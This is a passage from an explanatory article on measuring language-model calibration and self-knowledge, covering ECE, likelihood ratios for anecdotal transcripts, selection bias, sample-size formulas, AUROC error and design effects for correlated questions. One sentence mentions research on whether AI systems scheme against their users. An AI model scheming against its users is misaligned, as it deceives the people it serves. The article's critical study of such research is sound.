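The post also ranks the models by ECE: 0.068 for Sonnet, 0.073 for Opus and 0.082 for Haiku. Changing the grade of one answer out of 30 can move the ECE by 0.033, more than six times the difference between Sonnet and Opus. Opus averaged 89% confidence and got 97% right, so nearly all of its calibration error comes from too little confidence. The post instead explains Opus's score by saying that it is more confident and is penalized more for its errors.

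One of the published numbers must be wrong. According to the post, Haiku fell for 23% of the questions based on common misconceptions, but with five questions the share can only be a multiple of 20%. Haiku's total of 24 is also possible only if it got all five right. No other division of the 30 questions among the domains fits the published figures.

### A correlation of 0.995 from eight sports leagues

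A larger informal test appeared on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI researchers. An engineer wanted to know when to trust a model's answer in critical work, and collected 640 replies from Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast. Stated confidence was no help. The stability of repeated answers, however, predicted accuracy with an R² of 0.995. (R² measures how closely points follow a straight line, and 1 is a perfect fit.)

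Half of the 640 replies answer the question of how many hours of play each of eight sports leagues had in its 2023 season. Each model answered it five times per league, in two separate runs. The other 320 replies answer a screening question, asked with web search turned off, about the winning score in each league's final in five different years. The engineer averaged each group of five replies to the main question, which gave 64 points, and dropped the 12 where the model had declined to answer the screening question. The correlation therefore uses 52 averaged points from eight leagues. Before the screening, R² was 0.94.

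Much of the correlation follows from the definitions. Accuracy was one minus the relative error, and stability was one minus the standard deviation divided by the mean. Suppose the true figure is 1,000 hours and four replies out of five are exactly right:

| Fifth reply | Average accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| 850 hours | 97% | 94% |
| 700 hours | 94% | 87% |
| 400 hours | 88% | 73% |

These three points lie almost on a straight line, because one wrong reply lowers both measures nearly in proportion. Any set of mostly correct replies with an occasional wrong one would give a high R², and 79% of the engineer's replies were within 2% of the truth.

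The line doesn't hold when a model repeats the same error. For example, five replies of 700 hours would have an accuracy of 70% and a stability of 100%. Some of the points before screening were repeated errors like this, mainly from the Finnish women's basketball league and the Swedish hockey league, which have the least coverage online. The interesting hypothesis is therefore that a simple screening question can catch consistent errors, but there are only a handful of points to test it with.

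The engineer developed the procedure on half of the data and tested it on the other half, where the trend line was never off by more than 3.6 percentage points. That is more care than most informal tests receive, and one of the four models appeared only in the second half. But both halves used the same leagues and questions, so the test is weak evidence about other topics. The comparison between stated confidence and accuracy, which gave an R² of 0.02, also used mismatched measures. A stated confidence of 95% normally means a 95% chance of being right, but here a wrong answer that was 5% too high counted as 95% accurate.

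### A model that explained its own pattern

Some anecdotes consist of a single striking transcript. A commenter on LessWrong described an unverified Reddit post as the best example of metacognition in a language model that they had seen. *A Novel Emergence of Meta-Awareness in LLM Fine-Tuning* describes the experiment behind the post more fully. The experimenter fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten answers in which the first letters of the lines spelled HELLO. None of the answers mentioned the pattern. In a new conversation, the experimenter wrote "hello" and asked what was special about the model's response pattern. In the second line of its reply, GPT-4o explained that every line starts with the next letter of "Hello".

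How far should this change a reader's mind? The standard measure is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(transcript | self-knowledge) / P(transcript | imitation)

"Imitation" here covers every way of producing the transcript without self-knowledge, including a lucky guess. To update the odds that a model has self-knowledge, a reader multiplies them by the ratio of the transcript's probability under self-knowledge to its probability under imitation. Suppose a model with self-knowledge would give such a reply half the time and an imitator 2% of the time. The ratio is then 25, so a reader who began with odds of 1 to 20 on self-knowledge should end with odds of 25 to 20, a probability of 56%.

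A model's fluent remark about itself usually has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The narrator of the thirty-question test writes of its errors, "I genuinely cannot tell the difference from my side". A model that has learned from human writing about overconfidence could easily produce that sentence whether or not it is true.

The HELLO reply is more specific, so the ratio depends on how easily an imitator could produce it. The user's message began with "hello", and the first line of the reply happened to start with H. Once the second line began with "Every", the reply already spelled HE. One commenter told the original GPT-4o, without the extra training, to pay attention to the first letters of its lines. It wrote a HELLO acrostic and explained it in the third line. When the greeting was "howdy", it spelled HOWDY. The instruction was a large hint, so this doesn't reproduce the original result,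 but it shows that the greeting could have supplied the word.

The author's follow-ups support the same conclusion. Without "hello" in the question, the trained model identified the pattern no earlier than the third line. With the rarer string ICANSEE, neither 10 nor 250 examples were enough to make the model follow the pattern. Different training settings later produced acrostics of other words, such as SHINE and PULSE, but the author reported no model that described one of these without having seen examples of such descriptions.

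### What selection does to the ratio

The post says that such a reply appears "sometimes", without giving a count. This matters because people share the transcripts that surprise them. If someone tries m times and posts a success whenever there is one, readers learn only that at least one attempt worked, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. With the invented rates of 50% and 2%:

| Attempts | Chance of a success with self-knowledge | Chance of a success by imitation | Likelihood ratio |
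|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.18 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.2 |

The attempts don't have to come from one person. The arithmetic is the same if 50 people try once each and only the successful ones post, which can happen without anyone being dishonest.

A complete record can reverse the conclusion. If exactly one attempt in ten succeeded, the ratio would be about 0.06, or 17 to 1 in favour of imitation, because a model that succeeds half the time would rarely succeed only once in ten attempts. The same transcript can therefore be strong evidence for self-knowledge, weak evidence for it or good evidence against it, depending on attempts that readers never see.

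Details like these are often lost when a story is retold. *Revisiting some OOR results* (2025), a blog post, quotes the passage containing "sometimes" but then concludes that the model "totally knows" what it spells. Stories of failure lose details too. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary of the birthday paper, replaces DeepSeek-V3 with "a widely used chatbot". *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticizes research on whether AI systems scheme against their users by comparing it to the 1970s attempts to teach apes language, which relied too much on anecdotes and too readily attributed human traits to the animals. The criticism applies equally to reports of self-knowledge.

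Failures are easier to interpret than successes. A wrong birthday is wrong however the model arrived at it, so one verified case refutes the claim that a model always knows what it knows. But a correct self-description could be a guess or an inference from cues in the prompt, and someone has to rule out those explanations before one case can refute the claim that a model never does.

### From an odd case to a proper test

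A striking case can still be worth following up. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) examined two self-reports. They rejected a model's account of how it had written a poem or story, but accepted a model's correct inference of its own temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens) as a minimal form of introspection.

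*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) repeated the temperature test with more prompts and settings. The model's reports depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, it often reported a high temperature even when the temperature was low. Models were also no better at judging their own temperature than another model's. A model that only read its own text as an outside reader would also have succeeded in the original test, so that success had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

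The idea behind the HELLO story has more support. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that training a very small added component on examples of a behaviour could reliably enable models to describe that behaviour. The ability was specific to each domain. So models can sometimes report habits they have learned from examples alone, whatever happened in the original transcript, but this doesn't show that they know which of their answers are right.

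The commenter praised the HELLO example in a discussion of the Delegate Game, which tests that second ability. The model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose past results it has seen, aiming to maximise the team's score. A model that knows what it knows should hand over the questions it would get wrong, so it should be more accurate on the questions it keeps than on the full set. The model doesn't have to say anything about itself, which removes one opportunity for imitation.

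In the first results, six of nine models succeeded on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, typically gaining about 25 percentage points. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, the same models gained little or nothing. Some choices followed superficial cues. Claude Sonnet 3.5, for example, tended to pass on questions whose answer was a person, although it did about as well on those as on others. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), the later paper on the game, found that most of the models tested used an internal signal of confidence to some extent, even after controls for such cues, but that the ability was limited and depended on the context.

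## Calibration scores from small benchmarks: how many questions are enough

Many published calibration scores come from tests not much larger than the thirty-question one above. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, asked whether longer reasoning makes a model overconfident. They gave 47 trick questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They used four instructions, ranging from answering directly to exploring several approaches, and ran the full set of questions three times with each.

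| Reasoning | ECE (mean ± standard deviation over runs) | Mean confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.044 ± 0.015 | 0.493 |
| Light | 0.104 ± 0.034 | 0.249 |
| Medium | 0.050 ± 0.049 | 0.336 |
| Heavy | 0.015 ± 0.005 | 0.245 |

The paper concludes, with many caveats, that calibration is worst with light reasoning. Each condition had only about 40 to 50 usable answers. All three runs used the same 47 questions, so the ± figures leave out the further variation that a different set of questions would have added.

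The table has another problem that more questions would not fix. ECE can never be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, because it averages the size of the gap in each bin, so overconfidence in one bin cannot cancel underconfidence in another. The ECE for answers without reasoning should therefore have been at least 0.493. Either the two columns describe different answers or one of them is wrong. If the last column is right, calibration was worst without reasoning.

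In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) show how the number of questions alone affects ECE. DeepSeek-8B chose between pronouns such as "him" and "her" in 771 sentences, and a choice counted as right if it matched the stereotype that human annotators had identified. They drew 100 random subsets of each size and computed each subset's ECE. The last column below adds a correction.

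| Sentences | Mean ECE | Standard deviation | Corrected standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.263 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| 250 | 0.242 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.008 | 0.013 |

Ten times as many sentences should shrink the standard deviation by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of 10, but the published figures shrink by a factor of five because Sabir and colleagues drew each subset without replacement. Any two subsets of 500 from the same 771 sentences share at least 229, so their scores are bound to be similar, and subsets of all 771 would have had no spread. Dividing the published standard deviation by √(1 − n/771), where n is the subset size, roughly corrects for this. Scores on new sets of 500 sentences would have a standard deviation of about 0.013.

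### The chance level of ECE

The mean ECE fell by only 0.023 between 50 and 500 sentences because this model is badly miscalibrated. When the true gap in a bin is large, chance makes the measured gap too big about as often as too small. ECE is most inflated for the best-calibrated models because, when the true gap is zero, chance errors in either direction produce a positive gap, as they do for the reliability term.

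The size of the effect follows from the standard error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives n_b answers with confidence p_b. The share that is right will miss p_b by an error with standard deviation √(p_b(1 − p_b)/n_b). The average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Weighting each bin by its share of the N answers gives

chance level ≈ 0.80 × Σ (n_b/N) × √(p_b(1 − p_b)/n_b)

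With ten equally filled bins centred on 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, each n_b is N/10, and √(p_b(1 − p_b)) averages 0.397. The expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is then 0.80 × 0.397 × √(10/N), or almost exactly 1/√N. About one time in 20, its ECE will exceed 1.4/√N by chance.

| Questions | Chance level, ten equal bins | Exceeded one time in 20 | Chance level, every confidence 0.95 |
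|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.017 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.063 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.045 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.002 |

An ECE of 0.10 on 100 questions may therefore be due to chance, while the same score on 1,000 questions is strong evidence of miscalibration. The last column shows how much the ECE that arises by chance depends on the model's stated confidences. It is lower for a model that always states 0.95, because all the answers fall in one bin and answers with a 95% chance of being right vary less than answers with a 50% chance.

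The right ECE threshold varies from test to test, and researchers can find it with the simulation used for consistency bars. They compute the ECE for each of the thousand or more rounds of simulated grades, using the same bins as in the real test. The average of these ECEs is the chance level, and the threshold is the value that 5% of them exceed.

*TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that choose from a list of options, recommends judging calibration against the expected calibration error (ECE) that a perfectly calibrated model would get on a finite sample. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) simulated this baseline for Laya, a model of this type, on 1,065 items.

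| Type of question | Items | Mean confidence | ECE | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 options | 681 | 0.633 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| 11 or more options | 270 | 0.947 | 0.225 | 0.036 |
| Rating | 89 | 0.667 | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Yes or no | 25 | 0.843 | 0.154 | 0.195 |

The rule 1.4/√N gives 0.054 for the 681 items, close to the simulated 0.052. For the 270 items it gives 0.085, more than twice the simulated threshold, because most of those confidences are close to 1. On the 25 yes-or-no questions, Laya was right 96% of the time with a mean confidence of 84%, but 25 questions are too few to establish that it is underconfident.

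The result for the 681 items only just passes the threshold. The gap between the mean confidence of 63.3% and the accuracy of 68.7% is clearer evidence, because it is about three standard errors. ECE measures mismatch of any shape and so includes noise from every bin, which is why a test for one specific mismatch needs fewer questions.

### Estimators that correct for chance

A researcher can subtract the expected contribution of luck from the calibration error instead of comparing ECE with a threshold. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) studies this correction for the squared calibration error, where it gives Ferro and Fricker's corrected reliability term. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at confidence 0.90 and 85 are right. The squared gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.0025 and the correction is 0.85 × 0.15/99 ≈ 0.0013, which leaves 0.0012. The square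 root, 0.035, is the estimated typical gap, compared with 0.05 before the correction.

Kumar and colleagues added a proof of how many answers the correction saves. Estimating the squared error to within half its true value takes a number of answers roughly proportional to the number of confidence levels with the uncorrected formula, but roughly proportional to the square root of that number with the corrected one. Going from one level to 100 therefore multiplies the number of answers needed by about 100 without the correction and by about ten with it.

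Binning can also make the measured error too low. If a model is overconfident at 0.91 and underconfident at 0.99, the two errors can cancel out in a single bin for everything above 0.9. Kumar and colleagues measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, and at least twice that with more bins, for an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This problem matters for token probabilities and probe outputs, which can take any value. Stated confidence mostly avoids it because models use so few numbers that each one can have its own bin.

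*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) introduces ECE-sweep, which uses the data to choose the number of bins. It starts with two bins holding equal numbers of answers and adds one bin at a time, keeping the last number of bins before the share of right answers stops rising from each bin to the next. In simulations based on ten image classifiers, bins with equal numbers of answers gave less biased results than bins of equal width. ECE-sweep did best for realistic, somewhat miscalibrated models, while the subtraction method did better for perfectly calibrated ones. When used to choose among three ways of recalibrating each classifier, ECE-sweep picked the best one for seven of the ten, compared with three for ordinary ECE.

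Like the monotone fit for weather forecasts, ECE-sweep assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, which may not be true of language models. Round numbers also cause problems, because bins with equal numbers of questions have to split identical values when a model repeats one answer often enough. In Dai and Wang's study, Gemini stated a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions.

Even the better estimators need large tests. Roelofs and colleagues simulated confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1 and found that detecting a miscalibration of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 points. Their figures use the squared version of the error, which gives more weight to large gaps. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) used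 ECE-sweep on 30 open models, with question sets ranging from 421 to about 14,000 questions. If the simulation is a fair guide, the smallest set could be too small to detect an error that would be easy to detect with the largest.

A corrected score alone also doesn't establish whether a model is miscalibrated. *T-Cal* (2022) compared the corrected estimator of Kumar and colleagues with a statistical test on recalibrated image classifiers. The corrected calibration errors were typically very small and had no clear relation to the test's results. The correction removes the average effect of chance but not the random error in a particular sample, so a corrected score still needs an interval or a threshold.

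### Testing accuracy and a single confidence level

The simplest quantity to plan for is accuracy. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to the desired margin d and solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

A margin of 5 percentage points requires 139 answers if the model is right 90% of the time and 385 if it is right half the time. Like the other calculations here, this calculation assumes independent questions, so a test with several questions about the same passage needs more answers.

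The usual formula becomes unreliable in small tests even when no score is perfect. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of tests with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size they tried, from 3 questions to 100. They decline to say how many questions make the usual formula reliable, because the number depends on the case. They recommend the alternatives because they are as easy to compute and no worse in large tests.

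A calibration claim about one confidence level works the same way. Suppose a model says it is "90% sure", and a researcher suspects that such answers are right less often than that. Planning the test requires two error rates. The usual choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm when the model is calibrated and an 80% chance, called power, of detecting the suspected gap if it exists. For a stated confidence c and a true accuracy p, the number of answers at that confidence is

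n = [(1.96 √(c(1 − c)) + 0.84 √(p(1 − p))) / (c − p)]²

| Stated confidence | True accuracy | Answers needed at that confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 86 |
| 90% | 85% | 316 |
| 90% | 88% | 1,856 |

Halving a calibration gap roughly quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it, so large gaps need relatively few. A few dozen answers would usually have been enough to detect the gap of about 16 points that GPT-5.6-sol showed at high confidence.

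These numbers include only answers given at the confidence level being tested, so the full test has to be larger. GPT-5.2 stated 95% confidence on 42% of Dai and Wang's questions and was right on 85% of those. Detecting a gap between 95% and 85% takes 53 such answers, which at that rate requires about 126 questions. A model that stated 95% confidence on only 5% of questions would need more than 1,000.

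### Wrong answers limit what a test can say about resolution

Calibration at one confidence level leaves open whether confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones. For AUROC, the usual error formula comes from Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*. With AUROC A, R right answers and W wrong ones, the standard error is the square root of

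[A(1 − A) + (R − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (W − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (R × W)

Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the probability that two random right answers both have higher confidence than one random wrong answer. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the probability that one random right answer has higher confidence than two random wrong ones. For an AUROC of 0.75:

| Right answers | Wrong answers | Standard error | 95% margin |
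|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.049 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| 950 | 50 | 0.029 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 950 | 0.041 | 0.08 |

The last three rows all describe tests of 1,000 questions, but the margin is about twice as wide when one outcome is rare. The reason is easier to see in an approximation of the formula that holds when both groups are fairly large:

standard error² ≈ (Q₁ − A²)/W + (Q₂ − A²)/R

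With 950 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong answers contribute 0.00075 to the variance of the AUROC and the right answers contribute 0.00008. The wrong answers contribute more because AUROC depends on where they fall in the ranking, and there are only 50 of them. Adding right answers describes the rest of the ranking more precisely, but even an unlimited number would reduce the margin of error only from 0.057 to 0.054.

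Accurate models need larger tests because they give fewer wrong answers. To measure an AUROC of 0.75 within 0.05, a test needs about 360 questions if the model gets half of them right, 720 if it gets 90% right, 1,300 at 95% and 5,900 at 99%. The same benchmark therefore becomes less informative about self-knowledge as models improve. A model that gets 99% of 1,000 questions right gives only ten wrong answers, which leaves a margin of error of 0.12. Harder questions produce more errors, but the result then applies to those questions, and the model's confidence may behave differently on them than on the original ones.

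Showing that confidence carries any information about correctness is easier. If the true AUROC is 0.60, a test with 80% power to distinguish it from 0.50 needs about 260 questions when half the answers are right and about 690 when 90% are. The formula behind these counts assumes that confidences follow a particular distribution with few ties, so it is better for planning a test than for reporting results. After the test, bootstrapping the actual answers gives a safer interval for the AUROC.

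### The rules for medical risk models

Medical researchers face the same shortage when they test a model that predicts a rare event, such as the failure of a heart valve. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster et al., 2016) suggests having at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it before drawing a calibration curve. If wrong answers count as events, a language model that is right 95% of the time needs 4,000 questions to meet that rule, and one that is right 98% of the time needs 10,000, but few question sets for language models are that large.

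A fixed count ignores how the predictions are distributed. In *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model with a binary outcome*, Riley and colleagues (2021) therefore calculate how many patients are needed to estimate each performance measure with a chosen precision, then use the largest number. In their example, heart valves fail in 1.8% of patients, and the study needs 9,835 patients, about 177 of whom would have a failure.

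The calibration slope was the measure that required so many. To find it, researchers fit a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the log-odds of the forecast c, log(c/(1 − c)). A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, so high ones should be lower and low ones higher. The slope is hard to estimate when most forecasts are similar, as a language model's stated confidences usually are. For such a model, even 200 errors may be too few.

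### Comparing two models on the same questions

Many papers rank models, which requires a different calculation. Suppose one model gets 85% of 1,000 questions right and another gets 82%. If they answered different questions, the 3-point difference has a standard error of 1.7 points and could easily be due to chance.

If two models answer the same questions, most of the luck in which questions were chosen cancels out. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help show which is better. Suppose the models differ on 100 questions, with the first right on 65 and the second on 35. Equally good models would split those questions like coin flips, and 65 heads in 100 flips is three standard errors from 50. This calculation is McNemar's test, and here it makes an inconclusive difference clear without extra questions. Detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 2,400 questions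 per model if the models answer different questions, but about 870 if they answer the same ones and differ on 10% of them.

Published accuracies alone do not allow this comparison. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) had only the overall accuracies of nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after a correction for all 36 possible pairs. One was the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which would have been significant without the correction. Paired data would probably have separated more of the models.

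The same principle works for AUROC, ECE and the Brier score. The researcher bootstraps the difference between the two models' scores, drawing both models' answers to each question together. The resulting interval tends to be too narrow in very small tests. Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem with every non-Bayesian method they tried for paired accuracies.

Two perfectly calibrated models can have different average ECEs on the same questions. With 100 questions, a model that spreads its confidence over the whole scale averages an ECE of 0.10, while one that always states 0.95 averages 0.017. Ranking them by raw ECE would put the second model first, even though its confidence is less informative. Comparing each model's ECE with its chance level, which is the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model that states the same confidences, avoids this mistake.

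The claim about a model's own state also rests on a comparison between models. In the 2022 study, the advantage for self-prediction averaged 0.013 in AUROC. Detecting an advantage that small with 80% power takes roughly 6,400 questions for each pair of models, if the errors of the four AUROCs are independent. More questions would not reduce the variation between training runs.

### A claim about every domain needs a test in every domain

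An overall score can hide large errors in opposite directions. Laya's ECE was 0.073 across all 1,065 items, but the average of its ECEs for the four question types was 0.143. The model was overconfident by 22 points on questions with 11 or more options and underconfident by 5 on questions with 3 to 5 options. When Khan and Misri applied the same correction to all questions, the overall ECE rose to 0.173. A separate correction for each type reduced it to 0.039.

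The average of 0.143 overstates the problem, though, because it gives the 25 yes-or-no questions as much weight as the 681 questions with 3 to 5 options. Two of the four values in the average were within the range of chance. Splitting a test always raises the measured ECE, even for a model that is equally well calibrated on every part.

Splitting a benchmark into smaller groups makes its calibration scores less reliable. Among questions with 3 to 5 options, Khan and Misri report gaps from 22 points of underconfidence in Japanese to 15 points of overconfidence in Arabic, and warn that one correction cannot suit every category. But the test had only 322 items in 12 languages, or about 27 per language if they were evenly divided. The standard error for each language would be about 9 points, and 12 languages with identical calibration would typically spread over about 30 points by chance. The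 observed spread of 37 points is therefore weak evidence that calibration differs between languages.

Bowyer and colleagues argue that each sub-task of a benchmark needs its own analysis because its questions don't come from the same source as the rest. One of their examples is FrontierMath, which has about 300 research-level mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Even MMLU has only about 250 questions for each of its 57 subjects. With that many questions, a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence was spread over the whole scale would still have an ECE of about 0.06 in each subject by chance.

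As with consistency bars, more tests mean more false alarms. If a model is perfectly calibrated in 20 domains and each domain's test has a 5% false alarm rate, at least one test will raise a false alarm 64% of the time. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Detecting that answers given with 90% confidence are right only 80% of the time then takes 155 such answers in each domain instead of 86, or 3,100 in all.

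Showing that a model's calibration differs between two domains is harder than showing that it is miscalibrated in one, because both measurements are uncertain. If answers at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time in history and 80% of the time in geography, a test needs 199 such answers from each domain to detect the difference, whereas the self-test that reported geography as a blind spot had five geography questions.

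Correcting a model's calibration takes fewer graded answers than showing that the correction worked. Khan and Misri reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.143 to 0.089 using only ten items per type of question to fit the correction, but they needed the rest of their data to judge the result. The correction worked less well on unfamiliar material. The average ECE was 0.099 when they fitted the correction on six of their seven collections of items and tested it on the seventh, compared with 0.073 when the training and test items came from the same collections.

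### Questions needed for each claim

The table assumes independent questions and, for detection, a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power.

| Claim | Assumption | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is known within 5 points | Model is right 90% of the time | 139 questions |
| Accuracy is known within 5 points | Model is right 50% of the time | 385 questions |
| "90% sure" is overconfident | Such answers are right 80% of the time | 86 answers at that confidence |
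| "90% sure" is overconfident | Such answers are right 85% of the time | 316 answers at that confidence |
| "90% sure" is overconfident in each of 20 domains | Such answers are right 80% of the time in every domain | 155 answers at that confidence per domain |
| An observed ECE of 0.05 is more than luck | Ten equally filled bins | About 800 questions |
| Confidence carries some information | AUROC is 0.60; half the answers are right | About 260 questions |
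| Confidence carries some information | AUROC is 0.60; 90% of the answers are right | About 690 questions |
| AUROC is known within 0.05 | AUROC is 0.75; half the answers are right | About 360 questions |
| AUROC is known within 0.05 | AUROC is 0.75; 95% of the answers are right | About 1,300 questions |
| One model is more accurate than another | 85% against 82%; different questions | About 2,400 questions per model |
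| One model is more accurate than another | 85% against 82%; same questions, models differ on 10% | About 870 questions |
| A model predicts its own correctness better than another model does | Advantage of 0.013 in AUROC; half the answers are right | About 6,400 questions |

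## Six confidence ratings of one answer: correlated questions

The question counts in the table above hold only for independent questions. Researchers often give up independence deliberately, because asking one question in several ways produces more data at little cost. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, did this on a large scale. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 960 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA, a translated version of MMLU called MMMLU, and LSQA, a new set about the history, geography and culture associated with six languages. For each question, they did the following:

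1. Ask it in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi.
2. Each time, request the answer in each of the six languages, which gives 36 answers.
3. Show the model each answer again, with an instruction in each of the six languages to judge it "True" or "False", and calculate P(True) from the probabilities of those two words.

Each model therefore gave 216 ratings per question. The study contains 6.2 million ratings, but only 1.04 million answers and 2,880 questions.

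The six ratings of an answer share one grade, right or wrong, so five of the six rows add no evidence about accuracy. Yeom and colleagues therefore count each answer once. Counting all six rows would make the standard error of accuracy too small by a factor of √6, or about 2.4.

The extra ratings do show how confidence depends on the language of the instruction. One correct French answer got a P(True) of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French, and less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. On average the differences were much smaller. ECE was poor throughout, at 0.27 to 0.37, but it varied by at most 0.04 between instruction languages, and AUROC by at most 0.02. Because the six ratings share one grade, luck in which answers were right affects all six languages and mostly cancels out when they are compared. But the study used only one wording per language, so a difference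 between French and Korean could come from the translation rather than the language.

The languages of the question, the instruction and the requested answer affect different measures. On MMMLU, the question's language had the largest effect on accuracy, which was 0.198 higher for English questions than for Hindi questions, though translation errors probably explain part of the gap. On LSQA and TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.02 to 0.03 higher when the model was asked to answer in the language of the question or instruction, but calibration did not improve. Results from different language settings are therefore hard to compare.

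To estimate the uncertainty in accuracy, Yeom and colleagues bootstrapped whole questions, keeping all the answers to each question together. The models got 31.6% of the TriviaQA answers right, with a 95% interval of 30.1% to 33.2%. Treating the 345,600 answers as independent would have given an interval about a tenth as wide, from 31.4% to 31.8%.

They estimated the effects of matching languages on AUROC and ECE by fitting a regression to 2,160 combinations of model and languages per question set. They also resampled the ten models and tested whether the effect was consistent across them. They say that none of these methods accounts for the questions that the combinations share. Some of the resulting error cancels, because a question that is hard in every language affects matched and unmatched combinations alike. But matching might happen to help more on these 960 questions than on others,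 which would affect the results for all ten models. The agreement of nine or ten models on the AUROC effects is therefore better evidence about these questions than about new ones.

### The design effect

The amount of evidence lost to correlation depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. It equals the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. When ρ is 0, the grade of one answer doesn't help predict the others in its cluster, and when ρ is 1, the answers in a cluster are either all right or all wrong.

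Suppose a test has k clusters of m answers, so that N = km, and each grade has variance σ². The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. A cluster has m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) pairs with covariance ρσ², so

variance of a cluster's total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The k clusters are independent, so their variances add up. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average grade:

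variance = (σ²/N) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The usual formula has only σ²/N. The factor in brackets is the design effect. Its square root multiplies the standard error, and dividing N by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

For example, suppose someone writes 1,000 questions from 100 templates, ten from each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the questions are worth about 270 independent ones. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the margin of error is 4.8 percentage points instead of 2.5. Writing more questions from the same templates barely helps:

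| Questions per template | Total questions | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 326 |
| No limit | No limit | 333 |

The maximum is k/ρ, here 100/0.3, or about 333. The formula also covers the six ratings of one answer, where m is 6 and ρ is 1 for the grade, so the design effect is 6. It can also be used to estimate ρ from the width of an interval. The TriviaQA interval was ten times wider than the one for independent answers, which implies a design effect of about 100. With 360 answers to each question (36 from each of ten models), ρ must have been about 0.28, and the 345,600 answers were worth roughly 3,500 independent ones.

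Even a small correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size when clusters are large. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether earlier runs of "yes" or "no" verdicts in a conversation sway a model's next verdict. Twelve models judged 63 items, such as code samples and forum comments, producing 8,387 scores. The correlation between scores on the same item was only 0.066, but there were about 133 scores per item. The design effect is therefore 1 + 132 × 0.066 ≈ 9.7, and Temkit puts the effective sample size at about 870.

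That figure accounts only for the shared items. Scores from the same model had an even lower correlation, 0.026, but each model gave an average of about 700 scores, so the design effect for models is about 19 and the effective sample size is about 440. Temkit's 870 is reasonable for a claim about new items judged by these twelve models, but too high for a claim about models in general.

### Which correlation matters for which claim

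The medical dataset in *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) is an extreme example. Bayizere set out to build a program that judges how urgent patients' messages are in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. The specification required a million examples, and a generator produced them in 130 seconds by combining fewer than 200 phrases with different greetings, times and closing lines. In a later version, one sentence about a fever and a rash became 446 rows, which Bayizere counts as one observation. All 446 are labelled urgent because the sentence itself describes an urgent case.

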